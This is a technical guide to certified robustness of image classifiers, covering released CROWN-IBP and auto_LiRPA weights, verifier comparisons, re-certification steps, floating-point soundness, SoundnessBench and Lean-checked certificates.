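Researchers can compare their work with CROWN-IBP by downloading trained networks instead of training their own, which saves a lot of computing. Training DM-large for CIFAR-10 took about 101 GPU-hours, while bounding 10,000 test images with IBP or CROWN-IBP would take a minute or two at the speeds Lyu and colleagues measured on an MNIST classifier. The networks also come with published accuracies, so a user who gets different numbers knows that something in the setup is wrong.

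### The CROWN-IBP weights

Zhang and colleagues link to two repositories of trained networks, one for TensorFlow and one for PyTorch. The TensorFlow repository, Google DeepMind's *Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, lists five CROWN-IBP networks, all with the "large" architecture, DM-large. It reports the following accuracies in percent, where the attack is 20-step PGD.

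| File | Test radius | Clean | Certified | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mnist_0.2_large | 0.1 | 99.03 | 97.75 | 98.34 |
| mnist_0.4_large | 0.2 | 98.38 | 96.13 | 97.28 |
| mnist_0.4_large | 0.3 | 98.38 | 93.32 | 96.38 |
| mnist_0.4_large | 0.4 | 98.38 | 87.51 | 94.95 |
| cifar_2-255_large | 2/255 | 71.52 | 53.97 | 59.72 |
| cifar_8-255_large | 8/255 | 47.14 | 33.30 | 36.81 |
| cifar_16-255_large | 16/255 | 34.19 | 23.08 | 26.55 |

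The certified accuracies come from IBP, except at 2/255, where they come from the CROWN-IBP bound. The repository also has four networks trained with IBP alone. The weights are in a Google Drive folder. Nobody has changed the code for more than six years, so the evaluation script probably needs old versions of TensorFlow and its companion library Sonnet.

The MNIST file names give the training radius, which is why one file covers three test radii, but the CIFAR-10 file names give the test radius. The CIFAR-10 training radius in the paper was 10% larger, so certifying the 2/255 network at its training radius of 2.2/255 will give a lower figure than the published one.

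Only the 2/255 row agrees with the CROWN-IBP paper. The best 8/255 network in the paper had a clean accuracy of 45.98% and a certified accuracy of 33.06%, so the 8/255 file contains a different and slightly better network. On MNIST at 0.3, the downloadable network has a certified accuracy of 93.32%, compared with 92.98% for the best network in the paper. It is therefore best to check a download against the repository's table rather than the paper.

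A set of smaller networks appears to come from the PyTorch release. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) describes nine small and eight larger CIFAR-10 architectures that Zhang and colleagues released, each trained for both 2/255 and 8/255. The best of them certify 47.5% at 2/255 and 29.2% at 8/255, about six and four points less than the DeepMind files, respectively. Without further detail, "the released CROWN-IBP model" in a paper could refer to either set.

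### auto_LiRPA's models

The changelog of auto_LiRPA (2020) dates its trained networks to August 2020. The library's documentation still links to them and gives a command for evaluating each one, but it doesn't list their accuracies. The figures below are percentages that Xu and colleagues reported for the same architectures.

| Dataset | Architecture | Allowed change | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
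| CIFAR-10 | CNN-7 with batch normalisation | 8/255 | 46.29 | 33.38 |
| Tiny ImageNet | WideResNet | 1/255 | 27.82 | 15.86 |
| Downscaled ImageNet | WideResNet | 1/255 | 16.23 | 8.73 |
| SST-2 (text) | LSTM | 6 words | 79.4 | 76.6 |
| SST-2 (text) | Transformer | 6 words | 78.5 | 77.4 |

The two text models are on a developer's university web page. Such pages often disappear, so anyone who relies on these files should keep a copy.

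Retraining is possible if a file goes missing. According to auto_LiRPA's *Reproducing Our NeurIPS 2020 Paper*, the CIFAR-10 network needs two GTX 1080 Ti cards with loss fusion, Tiny ImageNet needs four, and the text models need one. But the CIFAR-10 schedule runs for 2,000 epochs, and a retrained network won't exactly match the published accuracies.

### Comparing training methods, verifiers and attacks

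Whether a released network is a good baseline depends on the comparison. A new training method should be compared with the best network CROWN-IBP can produce, and the older released networks are far from the best. At 2/255, the CROWN-IBP network that Kaulen and colleagues retuned reaches 60.94% certified accuracy, seven percentage points more than the released DeepMind network. A new method that reaches 58% would therefore beat the DeepMind network but not CROWN-IBP. The comparison must also use the same verifier for both networks, and preferably the same architecture and a similar amount of tuning.

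The age of the weights doesn't matter when comparing verifiers, because both get the same network, images, radius and time limit, so any difference in certified accuracy comes from the verifiers. The number of images the fast bounds leave undecided does matter. If the fast bounds settle nearly every image, a better verifier can improve certified accuracy only slightly.

A certified network is most useful for testing an attack. Only images without a certificate can be vulnerable, which sets a lower limit on the network's accuracy under any valid attack, whereas nobody knows how many vulnerable images an attack has missed on an ordinary network. If an attack breaks a certified image, there is a mistake somewhere. The attack may have left the allowed perturbation box, the attack and the verifier may preprocess images differently, or the verifier may have a bug or a floating-point error.

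### How much a better verifier could gain

Since no verifier can certify an image that an attack has broken, the largest possible gain from a better verifier is the verified error minus the error under attack. For the CROWN-IBP networks with the lowest verified error in the paper, where the attack was PGD with 200 steps, this gives

$$66.94-65.42=1.52\quad\text{points at }8/255,$$
$$46.03-40.28=5.75\quad\text{points at }2/255.$$

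On the full test set these are 152 and 575 images. Verifier papers often use a subset to save time. Wang and colleagues tested β-CROWN on 200 images, where the 1.52 points would be three images, too few to tell two verifiers apart. They mostly used adversarially trained networks instead. On one of these, CNN-B-Adv, CROWN certifies 21.5% of images and 65.0% survive PGD, so a better verifier could gain up to 43.5 points.

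The actual gain is usually smaller than the maximum. On CTBench's CROWN-IBP network at 2/255, a complete verifier added 2.3 points. The rest of the gap consists of vulnerable images that the attack missed and robust images that the verifier couldn't certify within its time limit.

For the 8/255 file that people can actually download, the published gap is 3.51 points instead of 1.52. Most of the difference probably comes from the weaker attack. In the paper, all three CROWN-IBP versions of DM-large at this radius had accuracies between 34.26% and 34.58% under 200 PGD steps, although their clean accuracies ranged from 44.73% to 54.53%. The file has 36.81% under 20 steps. The repository's IBP network for 8/255 offers a more direct comparison, because its clean and certified accuracies are exactly those of a network in Gowal and colleagues' paper. The repository lists 39.53% under attack, while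 the attack in the paper reduced the accuracy to 34.77%. (At 2/255, the repository's 59.72% is identical to the paper's figure for 200 steps, so it may not come from the 20-step attack at all.)

The same calculation can change which network looks better. At 8/255, Zhang and colleagues' network with a final clean-loss weight κ of 0.5 has a verified error of 69.55%, which is 2.6 points worse than their best. But its error under PGD is 65.74%, almost the same as the best network's 65.42%. The true robust accuracy is between 30.45% and 34.26% for the κ = 0.5 network and between 33.06% and 34.58% for the best one. These ranges overlap, so a complete verifier might find the two networks nearly equal or rank the κ = 0.5 network higher.

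### Attacks on the released networks

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack and tested it on about 50 published networks. AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any attack succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other using a loss that stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by a constant. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, changes the image at random and keeps the changes that help the attack, without using gradients.

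Their MNIST networks at radius 0.3 include one from the CROWN-IBP paper and one from Gowal and colleagues. The clean accuracies of these two networks match those of two DeepMind files, and the certified limit of the CROWN-IBP network also matches. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, after each attack.

| | CROWN-IBP network | IBP network |
|---|---|---|
| Previously reported attack | 96.38 | 93.88 |
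| PGD variant, cross-entropy loss | 95.32 | 94.79 |
| PGD variant, rescaled loss | 94.88 | 93.93 |
| FAB | 96.84 | 97.03 |
| Square Attack | 93.97 | 92.88 |
| All four (AutoAttack) | 93.96 | 92.83 |
| Certified | 93.32 | 91.95 |

For the CROWN-IBP network, the gap between attack and certificate shrinks from 3.06 points to 0.64, or 64 images. Its certified figure comes from IBP, the verifier that needs the least computation. The IBP network's certified figure comes from Gowal and colleagues' exact solver, and 88 images remain undecided. Of the nine MNIST networks compared, the CROWN-IBP network had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack. This is good evidence that certified training on MNIST makes networks more robust, not just easier to verify.

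Nearly all of the improvement comes from Square Attack. With only the three gradient-based attacks, Croce and Hein would have left a gap of up to 1.56 points on the CROWN-IBP network and might have concluded that IBP had failed to certify many robust images. Square Attack was also the strongest single attack on the other MNIST networks, except for one where it tied, but on CIFAR-10 the PGD variant with the rescaled loss usually did better. Running several kinds of attack therefore makes sense before attributing the remaining gap to the verifier.

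The certificates limited how much earlier claims could overstate robustness. AutoAttack lowered the reported robust accuracy of 13 of 49 deterministic defences by more than ten points, in one case from 64.25% to zero. The 96.38% reported for the CROWN-IBP network was also too high, but its certificates guaranteed at least 93.32%.

A network with a small gap on MNIST can still mislabel images in the box. At a radius of 0.3, each pixel can change by almost a third of the full brightness range, which can be enough to turn one digit into another. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes images within the certified radius that certifiably robust MNIST networks label differently than a group of people did. The certificate is correct in these cases, but the network should have changed its label.

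Ghiasi and colleagues used the released CIFAR-10 networks to ask whether a wrong label can come with a certificate. They altered images by more than ε, in ways that are hard to notice, and then computed certificates for the altered images. For the eight larger networks at 8/255, an average of 33% of the altered images got a wrong label and a certificate. The same networks certify only 29% of the original images with the right label. (At 2/255, the text of the paper gives a success rate of roughly 15%, but its table implies about 50% for the larger networks.)

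These certificates are mathematically valid. The model does give every image within ε of the altered image the same label, but that label is wrong. Certified accuracy on a test set excludes such cases because it counts only images the model classifies correctly. In a deployed system nobody knows the true label, so a certificate alone is no reason to trust the prediction.

### Re-certifying a downloaded network

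Published accuracies are a useful check, but a comparison should rest on figures computed with one setup. These steps catch the most common mistakes before the expensive part begins:

1. Record which file it is, with a checksum, and write down the training radius and the test radius separately.
2. Match the preprocessing. Pixel values, ε and any normalisation have to use the same scale, and the Tiny ImageNet networks expect 56 by 56 crops. Use 8/255 itself and not 0.031, which is about 1% smaller. Croce and Hein list results for these two radii separately.
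3. Reproduce the clean accuracy. The 8/255 DeepMind file should classify 4,714 of the 10,000 test images correctly, give or take a few because of rounding.
4. Reproduce the certified accuracy with the bound behind the published figure. For the DeepMind files this is IBP, except at 2/255, where the evaluation script needs the option `--bound_method=crown-ibp`.
5. Run a quick PGD attack on the correctly classified images that have no certificate, and discard the ones it breaks.
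6. Give the remaining images to a complete verifier with a fixed time limit.
7. Run a stronger attack, such as AutoAttack, on whatever is still undecided.

Step 3 is especially important when moving weights from TensorFlow to PyTorch, which most current verifiers expect. TensorFlow normally stores an image's colour channels last and PyTorch stores them first, so the convolution kernels need rearranging. The weights of the first fully connected layer do too, because the two libraries flatten the preceding layer in a different order. Forgetting to rearrange these weights causes no error message, but the clean accuracy will probably drop to around 10%.

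Replacing the published bound with a tighter one in step 4 is risky, because CROWN's default slopes can make an IBP-trained network look much worse. Using IBP on a network trained with the mixing weight β at 1 is the opposite mistake, and it lowers the result for CTBench's CROWN-IBP network at 2/255 by five points.

The quick attack in step 5 saves most of the verification time. These are the image counts for the two main CIFAR-10 files, calculated from the repository's table:

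| | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | 7,152 | 4,714 |
| Certified by the published bound | 5,397 | 3,330 |
| Broken by the published attack | 1,180 | 1,033 |
| Undecided | 575 | 351 |

With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the 351 undecided images at 8/255 take at most 98 hours. Without the attack, the verifier would have to check 1,384 images, which could take up to 384 hours. Most complete verifiers run an attack of their own first, so the actual saving may be smaller.

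The results should include the clean accuracy, the certified accuracy from each verifier, the accuracy under attack and the number of undecided images, along with the time limit, the hardware and the test images used. The time limit matters because the verifier may have needed more time to decide some images. Readers can't tell from the final certified accuracy alone whether an improvement came from the training or the verifier.

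### Figures from different verifiers

The most common error in comparisons is comparing certified accuracies from different verifiers. At 2/255, the published certified accuracy of the DeepMind file is 53.97%, computed with the CROWN-IBP bound, while that of the MTL-IBP network in CTBench is 64.41%, computed with MN-BaB, a complete verifier. The MTL-IBP figure is 10.4 points higher, but with the CROWN-IBP bound that network's certified accuracy is only 23.31%, so the older DeepMind network would appear better by more than 30 points.

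Running MN-BaB on both networks would allow a full comparison, but accuracy under attack already allows a partial one. No verifier can certify the DeepMind network above its accuracy under attack, which is 59.72%, whereas the MTL-IBP network has a certified accuracy of 64.41%. The MTL-IBP network is therefore more robust by at least 4.69 points. In CTBench, which uses the same architecture and verifier for both methods, MTL-IBP leads CROWN-IBP by 7.3 points.

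At 8/255, the same reasoning does not settle the question for the DeepMind file. The best certified accuracies of the retuned IBP and MTL-IBP networks in the previous section's table are about 35.3%. The DeepMind file has 33.30% with IBP and 36.81% under the 20-step attack, so its true robust accuracy could be higher or lower than 35.3%. The longer attack limits the network in the CROWN-IBP paper to 34.58%, so that network is less robust than the newer ones, though possibly by less than a point.

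### Newer weights

The best source of weights for a comparison with current training methods is the collection of 145 networks released on Hugging Face in *Pareto-front models for Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026). The networks lie on each method's Pareto front of clean and certified accuracy, and all were checked with a complete verifier. The collection should include CROWN-IBP networks, since CROWN-IBP is one of the four methods in the study. Users can search it by dataset, architecture, method and radius. A file list gives each network's training details, accuracies and SHA-256 checksum, and a loading function rebuilds the matching architecture. Together, these remove most of the work in the first three steps above.

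The collection also lets researchers choose a baseline with about the same clean accuracy as the new network and compare only the certified accuracy. With a single old model as the baseline, a new method often has higher clean accuracy and lower certified accuracy, or the reverse, so the comparison shows very little. However, Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test set, which puts a new method tuned on separate validation images at a slight disadvantage. A narrow loss to one of these networks therefore doesn't show that the new method is worse.

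The DeepMind file for 2/255 is still worth including when a paper needs to compare its results with older ones, because later papers have quoted that model's figures as their CROWN-IBP baseline. At 8/255, those papers quote the figures for auto_LiRPA's CNN-7, so that is the file to download for this comparison.

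## Checking that a certificate can be trusted

The certified accuracies quoted so far depend on the verifier being right whenever it reports an image as robust. Rounding errors and software bugs can make it wrong. Even a correct certificate covers only one small box around one input, and readers can mistake it for a broader guarantee.

### Rounding near a zero margin

The proofs behind IBP and CROWN assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers run both the network and the verifier in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds almost every result. Single precision, the usual format for neural networks, keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits.

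Rounding can change the verdict when a margin is close to zero. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 0.00000095 apart. For example, at some point in the box the true class might have an exact score of 10.0000004 and another class a score of 10. The exact margin is positive, so a proof about the real-valued network can succeed. In single precision both scores become 10, and the label depends on how the program breaks ties. If rounding in earlier layers lowers the first score by one more step, the network returns the wrong label. Rounding in the verifier can also raise a lower bound that should be −0.0000004 to slightly above zero, so that the verifier reports a proof it doesn't have.

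The order of additions also affects the result. In single precision, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, because the format cannot store 16,777,217. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Graphics cards split long sums into parts, so the order can change with the hardware, the library or the number of images in a batch.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, constructed adversarial images that exploit floating-point errors. They also got wrong results from CROWN, but only when they could change the network's weights or architecture.

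In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) added backdoors to an MNIST classifier that change its predictions depending on the numerical precision or the order of additions. One of these networks classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Another network's accuracy rose from 0.11% to 98.11% on the same graphics card when the batch size was increased from one image to ten.

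Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and DeepPoly, on four backdoored networks. All eight missed the backdoor that depends on precision and the best hidden of the three that depend on order, although the order-dependent one did not activate in any environment they tried. All eight caught the easiest one. The researchers also repeated an earlier attack that had fooled verifiers through numerical errors in their optimisation solvers, but it did not work on the double-precision versions of β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and DeepPoly.

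These results matter most to someone who verifies a network from an untrusted source. On an honestly trained network, rounding can change the verdict only for images whose margin bound is very close to zero, and the results don't show that this happens often.

### Outward rounding and safety thresholds

With outward rounding, the verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so the limits enclose the exact value of the real-valued network. Szász and colleagues prove that the limits also enclose the output of the deployed network if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding rules and order of additions. If the order is unknown or varies, there is no such guarantee. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

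Outward rounding is also awkward in practice. Standard matrix routines on graphics cards round to the nearest representable number, so a verifier needs special code to round outward. Using a fixed order of additions in deployment can slow the network down. LeCates and Wu state that Luna, like other leading tools, is sound only "modulo floating-point rounding".

A safety threshold is simpler. Instead of accepting any positive margin bound, the user requires it to exceed the largest error that rounding could cause. For a neuron that adds up $n$ products $w_jh_j$ in single precision, this error is at most about

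$$n\,u\sum_j|w_jh_j|,\qquad u=2^{-24}\approx 6\times10^{-8},$$

whatever the order of the additions. For the three-term sum above, the formula gives about 6, which easily covers the difference between 0 and 1. For a neuron with 1,000 products whose absolute values add up to 50, it gives 0.003. Later layers can magnify the error just as they widen IBP intervals, so a safe threshold for a deep network may be large enough to reject many valid certificates. The formula also assumes ordinary sums, which some fast convolution algorithms do not use.

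For an honestly trained network, a good first check is to count the certified images whose smallest margin bound is below, say, 0.0001. If only three of 10,000 images are below that threshold, errors smaller than 0.0001 can change the certified accuracy by at most 0.03 percentage points. Running the verifier in double precision reduces the verifier's rounding errors but not those of a network deployed in single precision.

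Jia and Rinard also suggest using quantised networks, which compute with integers. Integer addition gives the same result in any order unless the numbers overflow. The verifier then has to model the quantised network, including the rounding built into it.

Counterexamples also need checking, because one may be valid only within a tolerance. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that met the required conditions only approximately, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for disproving it. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues required the input to satisfy its limits exactly and recomputed the output in a fixed software environment. If the output missed the condition for a counterexample by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got full points, but the result did not count against tools that had verified the property. They acknowledge that results extremely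 close to the boundary can still depend on the details of the computation.

### Planting counterexamples to find bugs

Comparing the results of several verifiers catches some programming errors, but not when one tool reports a proof and all the others return "unknown". On a vision Transformer benchmark in the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported as proved every property for which no tool had found a counterexample. These results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

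Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore built *SoundnessBench*, a set of test cases with known answers. They trained small networks to misclassify one chosen point near the edge of each box and to resist attacks everywhere else in it. They kept a point only if neither AutoAttack nor PGD with 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps could find a counterexample in its box. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. Any verifier that claims to have proved one of these boxes robust is wrong. The benchmark also includes boxes without a planted counterexample, so that developers cannot assume every property is false.

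The table shows how many boxes with a hidden counterexample each tool wrongly certified. It includes only the networks where this happened. The counts for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT are for the versions that split neurons.

| Network | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, ε = 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, ε = 0.5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
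| Tanh, ε = 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Vision Transformer, 25 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Vision Transformer, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because both use auto_LiRPA. An average pooling layer replaces each small window of values with its mean, and the stride is the distance from one window to the next. auto_LiRPA assumed that the stride equalled the window size. When it didn't, the library returned wrong bounds without an error message. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Zhou and colleagues could not identify the cause of Marabou's failures, though its developers suspect the way it works with an external solver. Two other tools, PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou, made no false claims, but neither supports the vision Transformers.

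Making no false claims on SoundnessBench is only weak evidence that a verifier is sound. auto_LiRPA's bug caused no false claims on two other networks in the benchmark that also use average pooling. A verifier that proves little also has few chances to make a false claim, and α,β-CROWN verified only 17.5% of the boxes without planted counterexamples on the networks with three convolutional layers. The benchmark's networks are also tiny, with at most 75 inputs, so testing on them cannot reveal errors that occur only with larger layers.

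Users can run two quick tests on their own network. If they set ε to 0, no neuron is unstable, and CROWN's lower and upper bounds should both equal the network's output, apart from rounding. This test would probably have exposed the pooling bug. They can also run the network on random points and PGD points from the box and check that every neuron's value stays within its computed bounds. Ladner and colleagues describe a verifier, ACT, with a built-in check of this kind.

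The competition adopted SoundnessBench in 2025. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, every property in the competition version has a counterexample. Developers who know this could program a tool never to claim a proof on this benchmark, which the original mix of boxes was meant to prevent. In the 2026 competition, tools lost 150 points for a wrong answer on any benchmark and earned 10 for a correct one.

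### Checking certificates in Lean

Tests can find bugs but cannot rule them out. A proof assistant offers stronger assurance because its kernel, a small program, checks every step of a formal proof. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for defining, running and verifying neural networks inside the proof assistant Lean. The framework represents each network as a computational graph with a precise mathematical meaning, and uses that graph both to run the network and to compute bounds.

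TorchLean can compute IBP and CROWN bounds itself. George and colleagues proved in Lean that the IBP bounds enclose every value in the graph, for a supported set of operations. For CROWN, they proved the rules for some operations. TorchLean uses looser bounds for others or excludes them from its strongest theorems.

Lean can also check a certificate from an outside verifier. The certificate lists each neuron's limits and linear bounds, the slopes α of the lower lines and, where relevant, whether a ReLU is active or inactive. Lean recomputes the bounds at each node from those of the nodes before it. If they match the certificate, Lean checks that the final bounds imply the property. The outside verifier can use any search method and can contain bugs, because a wrong bound should fail the check.

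α-CROWN certificates are well suited to checking, because finding good slopes takes many steps but checking them takes only one more bound computation. A branch-and-bound certificate takes more work to check, because Lean has to verify every subcase and confirm that together they cover the whole box. TorchLean accepts a ReLU as active or inactive only if its limits already rule out the other state, so a β-CROWN proof that splits unstable neurons would apparently have to be rewritten to split the input box instead.

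So far, TorchLean has handled only small networks. One robustness test uses a linear classifier for 8 by 8 pixel digits, with 650 parameters and no hidden layer. It classified 349 of 360 test images correctly, and Lean certified 318 at radius 0.02. This may be an undercount, because the check compares separate limits on the class scores and loses the cancellation between them. The other test uses 30 properties of fully connected MNIST classifiers from the competition:

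| Method | Properties proved | Checked in Lean | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0 | yes | 6.1 s |
| CROWN | 6 | yes | 22.6 s |
| CROWN with imported slopes | 6 | yes | 14.2 s |
| α-CROWN on a graphics card | 13 | no | 7.7 s |

More than half of α-CROWN's results therefore have no Lean-checked counterpart in this test. George and colleagues describe TorchLean's own bound computation as suitable for demonstration-scale networks. DM-large, with about 230,000 hidden units, is far larger than any network in these tests.

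The six checked results still depend on unproved assumptions. For speed, the checker used Lean's built-in floating-point numbers, whose operations run outside the kernel, so the kernel can't be used to verify their rounding. TorchLean also has an exact model of single-precision arithmetic written in Lean, but in a test with a neural controller, one stage took about 1,212 seconds with this model, compared with 0.015 seconds in PyTorch. The competition networks also have to be converted for Lean by a Python script. If the script changes a network by mistake, Lean will check a property of the wrong network.

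### One input, one norm, one radius

A correct certificate covers only one box, so each new image needs its own. The certified accuracy on a test set estimates how often the network will get correct certificates on similar images. When certified accuracy is near 50%, the 95% margin of sampling error is about one percentage point with 10,000 test images and seven points with 200.

What a certificate covers depends on the norm as well as the radius. In 3,072 dimensions, the largest ℓ∞ box inside the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.25 has half-width $0.25/\sqrt{3072}\approx 0.0045$, or about 1.15/255. A certificate for this ball therefore does not cover the usual ℓ∞ box of half-width 2/255. Conversely, a certificate for the ℓ∞ box of half-width 8/255 covers an ℓ2 ball of radius only 0.031.

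Many harmless changes also fall outside the box. Brightening every pixel by 10/255 moves an image outside the 8/255 box, although it looks almost the same. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel can change the values along a sharp edge by more than half the brightness range. Testing robustness to such changes requires either separate experiments or a verifier whose input set describes them, for example as a range of brightness levels.

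A certificate does not show that the label is correct or that the image is genuine. The altered images of Ghiasi and colleagues often received certificates for wrong labels. Those images lie outside the original box, so the original guarantee still holds, and it also limits the attacker. Suppose an image $x$ has a certificate for the correct label and an altered version $x'$ has one for another label, both at radius ε. If no pixel differed by more than 2ε, the point halfway between them would lie in both boxes and would need two labels. So at least one pixel must change by more than 2ε, or 16/255 for a radius of 8/255. This limit doesn't help someone who receives only the altered image.

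Developers can measure part of this problem by running the verifier on every test image with the predicted label instead of the true one. If 3,300 images get a certificate for the correct label and 700 for a wrong one, 17.5% of all certificates belong to misclassified images. An attacker can make this percentage much higher than it is on ordinary test images.

### What a report of certified accuracy should state

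The details recommended for re-certifying a downloaded network, such as the weights file, the test images, the time limit and the number of undecided images, belong in any report of certified accuracy. To rely on the certificates, a reader also needs to know:

- the norm, and the radius in the units of the original input
- the version and settings of the verifier
- the precision of the verifier and of the deployed network, the rounding method, and the smallest margin bound that counted as a proof
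- the soundness tests that this version of the verifier passed, and whether they covered every type of layer in the network
- the number of misclassified images that also received a certificate
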